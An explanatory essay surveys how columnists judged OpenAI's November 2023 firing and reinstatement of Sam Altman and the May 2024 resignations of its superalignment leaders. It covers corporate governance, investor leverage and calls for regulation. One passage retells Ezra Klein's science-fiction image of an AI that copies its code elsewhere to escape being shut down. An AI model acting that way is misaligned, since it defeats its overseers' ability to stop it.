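# How columnists read OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and the 2024 departures of its safety leaders

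## The two episodes and the writers who judged them

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's superalignment team, resigned. The team researched how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. Leike wrote as he left that the company had put products ahead of safety.

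Columnists responded to both episodes immediately. OpenAI had promised to put safety ahead of profit and had built an unusual legal structure to enforce that promise, so its troubles looked like a test of whether a company can stay cautious under commercial pressure. The columnists also asked whether to believe people who warn of catastrophic risk from AI, meaning mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

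### How a charity came to run a company

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired it, Sutskever directed the research, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. The founding donors committed $1 billion, and the group expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

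That expectation did not last. By March 2019 the founders wanted billions of dollars for computing power, and OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" arm, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the amount they invested. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity.

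*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, by the nonprofit and tax law scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), traces OpenAI's chain of command at the time of the crisis. The nonprofit owned a small management company, through which the nonprofit's board controlled both OpenAI LP and another subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held 49 percent. The board governed regardless of who owned shares in the companies below it. OpenAI told investors in the subsidiary's operating agreement that it might never make a profit and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

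OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the company that earned the money but had no duty to investors. In an ordinary company, directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, typically only other directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

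Microsoft accepted those terms. It invested $1 billion in 2019, invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 made what OpenAI (2023) called a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment". The Fletcher School puts the total above $13 billion by 2024 and notes that Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board in return. The 2023 arrangement lasted until October 2025, when the for-profit side became a public benefit corporation with conventional, uncapped shares and the nonprofit kept control of it (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

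The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Sutskever, by then the chief scientist; and Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders needed one of the founders to form a majority.

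### The board crisis, 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman, apparently over a video call, and Sutskever gave him the news, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. In the statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board said a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. The directors gave no example, but their wording alleged a pattern. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a recap in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, misquoted the phrase as "less than candid", which could describe a single bad meeting.

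The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours (Fortune, 2023), and three senior researchers followed him.

*The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, from Read's newsletter, gives a day-by-day timeline of what came next. On Saturday Altman posted affectionate messages on X (formerly Twitter), and leading employees replied with heart emojis. On Sunday he came back to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate his return, but the 5 p.m. deadline he had set passed without a deal. Late that night the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

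Early on Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Sutskever changed sides a few hours later. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", he wrote on X. Around the same time, employees published an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it too. Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, counted more than 500 names, and CJR put the figure above 700 within three days. The signers also claimed that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

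The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. PBS NewsHour's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) places OpenAI's announcement of an "agreement in principle" late that evening. Other accounts give Wednesday, probably because of the time difference between San Francisco and the East Coast. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Two new members would join him. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the other newcomer was Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

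Altman's return became formal on 29 November, when OpenAI also announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that a committee of directors would oversee an independent review of the events. The committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. Columnists first tried to explain how a board with full legal authority had lost to the company's staff and largest investor.

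### The departures of May 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the superalignment team on 5 July 2023, before the crisis, with Sutskever and Leike as joint leaders. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and the company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. Sutskever's role shrank after November. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he took no part in its work after Thanksgiving.

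Several safety researchers had already left OpenAI by the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April, William Saunders had left earlier, and OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

On Monday 13 May 2024 OpenAI showed GPT-4o, a model that works across text, audio and video and talks in a lifelike voice. Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations the next day. Readers commenting under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running post on the forum LessWrong, remarked on the timing. One guessed that the company had used the launch to draw attention away from the resignations, and another that the two men had chosen the timing themselves, but neither gave evidence.

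Leike must have announced his resignation on Tuesday 14 May, because Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, quoted his post "I resigned" on the morning of Wednesday 15 May and dated it to Tuesday. Kahn's article of 21 May puts the announcement on Friday 17 May. Sutskever had left on friendly terms, "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", but on the Friday Leike explained his own resignation by writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

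News that the team was being disbanded came out the same day. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. The company said this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). In Kahn's account, however, Leike resigned first, and the company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

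Within days, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI's exit paperwork contained a non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. On Saturday 18 May Altman apologised for a clause in the same paperwork that put departing employees' equity at risk, and said he had not known about it. He and Brockman also replied to Leike that day, thanking him and promising to keep raising the level of safety work. On 21 May Kahn reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to its 20 percent.

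### Doomers, effective altruists and accelerationists

Much of the commentary sorted the people in these events into camps, using names that those people often reject. "Doomer", a word used mostly by critics, means someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is a cruder variant from arguments on X. In a post that Read quotes, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, blamed Altman's firing on "some EA, decel, AI safety coup".

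"EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. Part of it made AI risk a leading cause, so it partly overlaps with the AI safety movement, the researchers, funders and campaigners who treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. A person can work on AI safety without being an effective altruist, and many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Adherents use the name for themselves, but in November 2023 critics also used it as an accusation, because two of the directors who fired Altman had links to the movement. Writers differed on how strong those links were. CJR described Toner as widely seen as "a leading figure" in effective altruism, while Read wrote only that she and McCauley had ties to it and to institutions near it.

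Their opponents are called "accelerationists", people who want AI development to go faster. Some enthusiasts use the label for themselves, usually in the form "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, while others are given it without choosing it. CJR applied it to the school of thought around Yann LeCun, then a leading researcher at Meta, who argues that people who predict doom overstate the danger. Using the label this way blurs two positions, since someone can think the danger is overstated without wanting AI development to go at full speed.

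Read laid out both camps for newcomers but called the division glib. Many AI scientists fit neither camp, because they consider AGI impossible, very distant or too poorly defined to matter. He argued that OpenAI's own people belonged to both, since they were trying to build AGI before anyone else and believed there was a strong possibility that it could destroy the world.

### Opinion staff, reporters, guests and newsletter authors

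The word "column" covers any signed argument in the press, and the best-known columns on OpenAI came from writers who worked under different rules. Ezra Klein and David Brooks wrote for the opinion section of *The New York Times*, which the paper runs separately from its newsroom. Opinion columnists are expected to take positions, including on what governments ought to do, and they write about many subjects. Kevin Roose wrote about technology for the same paper from the news side. A news-side columnist may interpret events and write in a personal voice, but he answers to news editors and reports on a beat.

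Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote as guests. Guest writers usually apply a thesis from their own research to the week's news, and they are unlikely to have sources inside the company. Casey Newton owns and writes the newsletter *Platformer*. He reports as well as argues, and he doesn't answer to a newspaper editor. Newsletters give writers a great deal of freedom. Read, for instance, wrote 5,700 words about the OpenAI affair while telling his subscribers that it was not an important story, and he described his own perspective as "idiosyncratic and highly biased".

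### What a columnist could know in the first week

Anyone writing between 17 and 24 November 2023 could draw on the board's statement, the staff letter, posts on X and OpenAI's own description of its structure. *The Atlantic* soon described a power struggle between a faction eager to commercialise and one afraid of the technology. *The New York Times* reported that Altman had complained to Toner about a research paper she had co-written, which he thought criticised OpenAI's safety efforts and praised those of a rival, Anthropic.

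Nobody outside the board could say what Altman had been less than open about. On 22 November The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI* (2023) still described the full details of the firing as unknown. Even Shear, whom the board had just hired to run the company, was reportedly telling people he would not stay unless the directors put their reasons in writing. He had already posted that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Reuters offered another explanation, a research advance called Q*, but other sources soon cast doubt on it.

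Writers supplied their own explanations. Just after Altman's reinstatement, Read published a short version of the story that attributed the firing to a feeling that Altman was not taking safety seriously. His longer timeline, later in the piece, includes Shear's denial. Toner gave her own account on 29 November, in a post that Aprill and colleagues quote. She wrote that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Columnists who had filed in the first week had to judge the firing without her account.

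## The view that money defeated caution

Kevin Roose's column *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now* is the best-known version of the most common reading of the board crisis. He wrote it for the *New York Times* just after OpenAI took Altman back, and the website Portside reprinted it. Roose thought the five days were above all a fight between two visions of AI, though he granted that people could also call them a boardroom drama or a tug of war over a start-up. In one vision, AI is a powerful new tool, like the steam engine or the personal computer, that can bring prosperity and make "gobs of money" for businesses. In the other, it is more like an alien life form, a "leviathan" that people must restrain so that it does not take over and kill everyone. Roose concluded that "Team Capitalism" had beaten "Team Leviathan."

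Roose based this view mostly on the change of directors. He saw Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as representatives of the academics and futurists who had thought about AI a decade earlier, with both fear and awe. Taylor, one of their replacements, had led the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk, and Summers, another, was "the Ur-capitalist". Roose conceded that cautious people might still get seats on the new board, but they would not be able to shut the company down instantly, as he believed the old directors could. Microsoft and the thousands of businesses that used OpenAI's technology stood to benefit, because a conventional board was less likely to force them to change supplier in a hurry.

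Roose added that the outcome was "perhaps" inevitable. In 2015 powerful AI was still a thought experiment, and many people in the field could treat protecting it from capitalism as a top priority. By 2023 millions of people used ChatGPT every day, and companies were spending billions on AI, hoping to cut their labour costs. He thought it unlikely that people who wanted to slow such a technology would keep governing it with so much money at stake. It is hard to tell whether he regretted this. He ended with "Full speed ahead", which sounds more uneasy than approving, but he never argued that the old board should have won.

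### Who regretted the outcome

Acemoglu and Johnson openly regretted that money had defeated caution in their guest essay for the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI’s drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (2023). They began by declaring that people who care only for speed and profit now control the future of AI, and warned that most of us "will not enjoy the consequences". They traced the hurry to venture capitalists, who put most of their money into whatever grows fastest, even at a huge loss, and to a technology industry that has come to treat disruption as a religion. OpenAI no longer needed venture capitalists, because Microsoft had committed $10 billion, but Altman had spent years among them. He used to run Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator whose application form asks founders to describe a time they "hacked" some non-computer system to their own advantage.

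Acemoglu and Johnson worried about different harms from those in Roose's leviathan story. They wrote about jobs, wages, democracy and the hatred that people spread on social media, and did not mention human extinction. A reader who thinks catastrophic risk is nonsense could still share all their regrets. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the same newspaper, also read the crisis as big technology companies defeating safety concerns.

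Will Dunn (2023), in *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests*, written for the *New Statesman*, was harder on the directors who lost. He compared them to Thomas More, whom Henry VIII beheaded for putting God before the king. In his view, they held a kind of priestly office and mistook it for power. OpenAI was approaching a valuation of $86 billion and had lost an estimated half a billion dollars or more in the previous year, a loss that Microsoft was willing to carry. The company had advised investors to think of their money as a donation, but Nadella did not see Microsoft's $13 billion that way. Dunn wrote that "the money was always going to win", where Roose had qualified his judgement with "perhaps".

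Dunn made the directors sound stranger than they were by writing that the board existed to decide when the machine was sentient. OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which it could do without being sentient. Dunn regretted the lack of any outside control. He concluded that AI companies would never regulate themselves and that governments would have to regulate them. Ezra Klein, who wrote about the board as an "off switch" that had failed, reached a similar conclusion.

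Eric Levitz, in *New York* magazine, thought OpenAI's founders had made two mistakes. They had believed that a corporate structure could let a board overrule investors who supplied billions of dollars, and that a single company could get far enough ahead to work out safety measures before less scrupulous rivals caught up. Once the power of large language models became obvious, every technology giant interested in the field poured money into it, and a company that answered to a cautious board was bound to fall behind. If Levitz was right, the directors would have had little influence over the pace of AI even if they had kept Altman out.

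Levitz thought only governments could set that pace, and that they would struggle too, because each would fear that its rivals were carrying on in secret. He had little sympathy for the board's purpose, and wrote that the fear of extinction arguably owed more to science fiction and millenarian theology than to evidence. But he did not support the winners either, and closed with a sour joke about profit maximisers owning the place.

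Ann Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, gave the board its firmest defence. Skeet works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and wrote for *Fortune* as a guest. She argued that a nonprofit's directors must see that it fulfils its mission, so they have cause to act if they believe the chief executive is failing to pursue it. If the mission called for moving slowly, they had to do so whatever investors thought. She criticised Altman for spending time on two other companies he wanted to start. She also criticised Toner for publishing a paper about OpenAI while on its board, which she considered a conflict of interest, and thought Toner should have resigned if she felt strongly about writing it.

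Skeet partly saw a difficulty with her defence. Directors must also look after the organisation's assets, and she pointed out that OpenAI could neither research nor deploy anything if most of its staff left or its funding ran short. The directors therefore carried out one duty in a way that risked breaching another. She did not say which should have come first. She ended by observing that the founders had designed the board to set profit aside, while the employees "may be more profit-oriented".

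Of the columnists who accepted that money had won, Ben Thompson came closest to welcoming it. He published *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* in his business newsletter, *Stratechery*, on Monday 20 November, when Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. He wrote that the greatest loss of the weekend was "a necessary one", the myth that anything other than a for-profit corporation is the right way to organise a company. Thompson had always been nervous about Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI, because he believed that having to make money and answer to shareholders restrains messianic impulses. Even so, he thought the directors had done their job if they believed that Altman was not serving the mission.

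In Ireland's Business Post, *OpenAI tug-of-war shows that when the chips are down, money talks* declared that an old fear had come true, and that one or two companies that put profit before safety now held the power over AI. Katharina Pistor (2023), a professor of comparative law at Columbia, made the most pessimistic version of the argument in *In AI, capital wins again*. She wrote that if states cannot protect their citizens from capital, a small nonprofit with a few well-meaning directors "never stood a chance". If governments give way to capital as readily as Pistor believes, Dunn's remedy of having them restrain AI companies may fail too.

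### How a board with full legal authority lost

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the crisis, Guest and Meaker (2023) asked the philosopher Toby Ord about that assurance for *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. He replied, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Microsoft had also treated nonprofit control as a selling point. A week before the firing, its president, Brad Smith, asked a conference audience in Paris whether they would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one man. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, he was praising OpenAI at the expense of Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

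The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court overturned their decision. This was not enough, as Bloomberg Opinion finance columnist Matt Levine explained on the Monday of the crisis. The board held all the governance rights and the investors held none, he wrote, "But they have the money" (quoted in Maria Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*).

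Governance rights are powers over a legal entity, such as the power to choose its chief executive. Their holders can keep them for as long as they like, but the entity needs cash, computers and people, and whoever supplies these can stop. Levine asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft.

OpenAI's most obvious need was cash. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion, but Thompson noted that it had not yet paid out much of this, and that part of the money was credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI had kept Microsoft off its board, but it relied on the company for both future funds and the machines it trained its models on. Gary Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, quotes Jeremy Kahn's judgment that OpenAI's governance structure had been "basically a time bomb" since Altman's first deal with Microsoft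 in 2019. Jessica Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, wrote that the structure was meant to limit any one corporation's control over AGI.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is less clear than most columnists made it sound. Andrew Stuttaford, in *AI*, gives the usual figure of 49 percent and attributes Microsoft's lack of a board seat to its wariness of antitrust enforcers. However, according to a 2023 *Financial Times* headline listed in a bibliography by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, Microsoft had "no equity" but stood to receive big profits. Almost a year after the crisis, Levine (2024), in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, quoted a report that the two companies were still negotiating how an investment of nearly $14 billion should translate into shares. Whatever its stake, Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal. "Surprises are bad," Nadella said on the Monday evening,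 according to Fortune (2023), and he asked for changes to OpenAI's governance.

Microsoft's greatest advantage was a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI. Thompson explained that this included the source code and the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Microsoft could therefore keep using OpenAI's existing technology even if OpenAI collapsed, and lacked only the people who knew how to develop it further. Nadella gave those people somewhere to go by hiring Altman and Brockman. Thompson reckoned that Microsoft had in effect bought OpenAI "for $0", without the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

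On Monday Microsoft confirmed that it was ready to hire every OpenAI employee. By that night 743 of the company's 778 employees (95.5 percent) had signed the letter threatening to leave, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. If they had all left, the directors would have been in charge of 35 people. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because the employees had somewhere else to work if they resigned.

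The employees also had a great deal to lose if the board held out. OpenAI had arranged for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, in a deal due to close within weeks. At that valuation, a 0.01 percent stake would be worth $8.6 million on paper, but it might be worth nothing if the company fell apart. Moving to Microsoft would have kept the employees in work but would not by itself have saved the sale. The best outcome for them was for Altman to return and OpenAI to survive, which is what they demanded in their letter.

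The directors' one remaining option, an extreme one, was to let the company fail. In *OpenAI*, his column of Tuesday 21 November, Levine thought the board could be right in principle that this would serve the mission. The mission was to build AGI only if it was safe, so a board that found it unsafe should "delete the code and burn down the building". The staff could not be trusted with that decision, because they were there to do the work. But Levine also saw that destroying OpenAI would achieve little. Competitors would gladly hire the staff and Microsoft already had its licence, so the technology would survive at companies over which the directors had no authority.

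### Whether the employees were simply protecting their money

The *OpenAI* column also makes the staff look less mercenary than most versions of this reading do. Levine compared OpenAI with a charity for the homeless that must choose between spending a donated dollar on food and spending it on salaries. A charity's employees usually care more about its mission than the directors do, since the directors only turn up for occasional meetings, but employees also have rent to pay, and a board exists partly to manage that conflict. At OpenAI the conflict was about more than pay. People who were truly nervous about AGI probably would not be the first to build it, so to get there first the company had to hire brilliant and driven researchers, who tend to be keener on building AI than a mission of "only if it is safe" would allow.

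On this account, a researcher could have signed the letter without thinking about the share sale. Levine thought the researchers would find it condescending for outsiders to interrupt work they believed in. The directors had also refused to explain themselves, which was a good reason to distrust them whatever one thought about AI safety. Some people may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. Nobody can now separate these motives from the wish to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Levine said that if he had to bet on who was right about AI, he would bet on the staff.

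"Money won" covers two claims. There is good evidence that Microsoft's leverage came from its cash, computers and licence. The claim that 743 employees gave up caution for the sake of their shares is a guess about their motives.

### Brooks's hope and the fear of a faster race

David Brooks had met some of those employees, and he did not think money was their main motive. In *The fight for the soul of AI* (2023), a *New York Times* column that the Oman Observer reprinted, he described visiting OpenAI in May 2023 and talking to employees who had volunteered on a sign-up sheet. He met researchers who had joined OpenAI when it was little known, and whose parents wondered why they did not get a job at Google. One of them, Mark Chen, remembered feeling apprehensive on the day the company released its image generator DALL-E 2, and wondering whether they had got the safety right.

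Brooks called OpenAI a "fruitful contradiction", a for-profit company under a nonprofit board, with a culture somewhere between the two. Its people wanted to discover things, sell products and do it all safely. He asked whether one organisation, or one person, could keep pursuing all three aims. Roose had declared the contest over, but Brooks left the question open, though he was not very confident. During his visit he had told himself "This isn't going to last", because there was too much money around and the researchers were in a race to release products, whether they knew it or not.

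His hope depended on the company's culture and, by the end of the column, on whether Altman would preserve the contradiction or give in to the pressure to go faster. That is a weaker safeguard than the one OpenAI had just lost, a board that existed so that nobody would have to rely on the chief executive's restraint. Later reporting also weakened the case for that hope. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. According to the summary, OpenAI had weakened or abandoned its safety commitments under commercial pressure and closed most of its safety teams.

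Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued that the crisis would speed up the race to develop AI. This was plausible, because a company that had just watched a cautious board nearly destroy $86 billion of value would hesitate to set up a similar one. Thompson expected Google in particular to come under pressure, because its shareholders would compare its slowness with Microsoft's readiness to take risks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, told a reporter that the push for dominance was producing "a race to the bottom", with companies releasing products before anyone fully understood how they could be used or misused.

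Still, AI companies were already racing each other before the board acted. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI brought GPT-4 to ChatGPT, and West's complaint was about that competition. If AI companies moved faster after November 2023, the crisis may have contributed, but so did ChatGPT's success, and it is hard to say how much they would have sped up without the crisis.

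### Whether caution was the loser

This view has held up well as an explanation of who won. Investors kept using their leverage after the old directors left. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance. The lawyers had a reason to say this, because OpenAI wanted approval for a new structure, and Bloomberg had reported that one of those rounds attracted more money than the company needed. Even with that demand, OpenAI found it worthwhile to offer investors more ordinary terms.

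Roose's verdict makes the victory look more complete than it was. Altman came back without a board seat and faced an independent review, while D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, stayed on the board. Acemoglu and Johnson described the old board as "academics and experts", and Dunn wrote of scientists and academics. D'Angelo fits neither description well, because he was the chief executive of Quora, a technology company.

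The larger assumption is that the directors acted for the sake of safety. If they didn't, Team Leviathan had no part in the dispute. Most of these writers knew they were guessing. Acemoglu and Johnson called worry about commercial haste only "the most likely interpretation" and conceded that the truth might never come out. Skeet wrote that nobody knew how Altman had been less than straightforward. Marcus, who knew some of the former directors, told Dunn that their statement read as if Altman had been "cooking something" and had not been clear about it. Marcus thought this pointed to expansion plans rather than a dangerous new machine. Thompson had long opposed the doomers, and he said he distrusted the story of doomers wrecking a company because it suited his views.

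OpenAI's leaders gave conflicting accounts of whether safety concerns led to Altman's firing, so columnists could find support for either view. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Sutskever told employees the firing was needed to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then ruled out safety practices as the cause.

Levine's explanation holds whatever the directors' reason for firing Altman. Microsoft would have had the same licence, and the employees the same shares, if the directors had fired him for misleading them about something unrelated to AI risk. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a company's funders and staff can overrule a nonprofit board. It is weaker evidence that they will do so when the board is acting out of caution, because the directors never publicly told the staff that Altman was being reckless. If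 they had, and had given their reasons, some of the 743 employees who signed the letter might not have done so.

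## The view that companies cannot restrain themselves and governments must

Ezra Klein concluded from the board's defeat that nobody can rely on an AI company to stop itself, however carefully its founders design it, and that the job belongs to governments. He made this argument in *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess*, his *New York Times* column of 22 November 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in full in *Ezra Klein on AI*. Six months later Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, said much the same in *The Economist*.

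### The off switch that did not work

Klein opened with a familiar science-fiction plot in which engineers build a powerful AI, get scared and try to shut it down, but find that it has copied its code somewhere else. He thought OpenAI's directors had run into the same problem with a company they could not shut down.

OpenAI's founders considered AI too powerful for either profit-seeking corporations or power-seeking states to control, so they set a nonprofit board above the business that raised the money. Klein took this to mean that the directors should be able to push an off button, as they did when they fired Altman in November. The best explanation he had heard in his reporting was the one the directors gave, that Altman had made it hard for them to control the for-profit. Klein attributed the trouble partly to slow or misleading communication and partly to the pace of business, with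 its contracts, promises to employees and new products.

Klein argued that the board's attempt to stop the company failed. Nadella could not prevent the firing, but he could make it "hollow" by offering Altman and the staff jobs at Microsoft. Klein wrote that the for-profit had shown it could "just reconstitute itself elsewhere". Even if OpenAI had vanished, he noted, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Inflection were building similar businesses around similar models. "Capitalism is itself a kind of artificial intelligence", he added, and it had copied OpenAI's code long ago. He concluded that making AI serve humanity was "too important to be left to corporations, no matter their internal structures".

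Klein did not know whether the directors had been right to fire Altman, but he was certain they had made no public case that would justify it. That doubt weakens his argument less than it weakens Roose's, because the board's failure to keep Altman out showed that it could not restrain the company, whether or not it had good reason to fire him.

Klein's off button is the weak point in his argument, because the directors never told anyone to stop training a model or withdraw a product. They replaced the chief executive twice and expected the company to carry on. Klein could answer that a board too weak to choose its own chief executive could hardly halt the company's work, and for this board he is probably right. But employees who revolted over an unexplained firing might still have obeyed an order to shelve a model they had seen misbehave, though nobody has tested this.

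### Whether governments have a switch

Klein discussed the board crisis alongside a quieter event, President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which he described as groundwork for regulation rather than regulation itself. The order showed that the government would pay special attention to models above certain thresholds of complexity and computing power. AI safety researchers had wanted this, and Klein welcomed it because the alternative was to regulate only how people use a model. The order also covered watermarks for AI-generated content, cybersecurity, and tracking materials that could be used in biological weapons. For the time being it mostly called for reports and consultations, but some venture capitalists still accused the government of trying to "ban math".

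Klein then imagined American regulators who see something alarming and want to crack down on the biggest models. To prevent a terrible harm, they must act while it is still theoretical, and the people who stand to lose money will insist that it will never happen. The evidence may be in proprietary data that the regulators cannot publish. Other countries may treat American caution as a chance to take the lead, and lure companies away with looser rules. Klein recalled that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX moved to the Bahamas for looser rules.

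The directors had been in a similar position. They too had legal authority, had reasons they would not or could not publish, and faced a company that could move. An essay on the legal website Lawfare adds that regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, that AI may widen this gap, and that the industry may capture its regulators. Klein was pessimistic only about the case where AI's capabilities keep rising exponentially. He thought governments could keep up if the technology advanced step by step. His column argues well that governments must restrain AI companies, but it gives much weaker reasons to believe they can.

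The comparison slightly overstates boards' power. A board cannot stop its staff from doing the same work at Microsoft, whereas a government can forbid the work at both companies, and moving a company abroad is harder than moving its staff to another employer. But governments can change course. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Klein feared that French, German and Italian objections might stall the European Union's AI rules, but the EU adopted them in 2024.

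### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* on 26 May, less than two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned. They recalled joining the board, McCauley in 2018 and Toner in 2021, "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a blueprint for others. They now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They extended this conclusion to all companies by arguing that if any could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit with a laudable mission and had kept a board whose mandate was to uphold it.

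The former board members stood by their firing of Altman. Worlab's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024), a repost of a Business Insider report, quotes them saying that senior leaders had complained of a "toxic culture of lying" under him. They also saw his return to the board in March 2024 and the loss of senior safety staff as bad signs. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, they accepted that many of the industry's own efforts were genuine but thought that companies' rules for themselves could not be enforced without outside oversight.

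They also did not trust governments blindly. They warned that bad laws could burden small companies, and that lawmakers had to stay independent of the leading AI firms and watch for rules that protect early movers from competition. They had reason to worry, because a month earlier the US Department of Homeland Security had announced a 22-member AI safety board that included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet.

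Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in the same magazine that Thursday, in what Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) called "the week of dueling op-eds". They presented OpenAI as a leader in safety and rejected the former directors' version of events, citing the outside review they had overseen. They wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact (Kachwala, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). They agreed that AI needs effective regulation and said OpenAI was already talking to governments.

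Both pairs therefore wanted rules, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI deserved trust until the rules came. On Altman's honesty, Toner and McCauley described how he had treated the old board, while Taylor and Summers described how he treated the new one. These accounts could both be accurate, since Altman had good reason to be candid with the new board after the old one fired him for a lack of candour.

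On safety, the new directors could point to the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had formed two days before the reply to make recommendations on critical decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors leading it. Because the committee included the chief executive and could only advise, it was weak evidence of a check on him, though it was too new to judge by results. Altman left the committee that September.

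Taylor and Summers barely addressed Toner and McCauley's central claim, which was about profit. Six months of good relations between directors and management don't show what would happen if the directors wanted to stop something lucrative. But Toner and McCauley's experience doesn't fully support their claim either, since a chief executive can mislead the board of a hospital or an opera house without any profit motive. Their experience bears on profit mainly because people with a financial stake in the company got the firing reversed. Their essay is also the losing side's explanation of its defeat.

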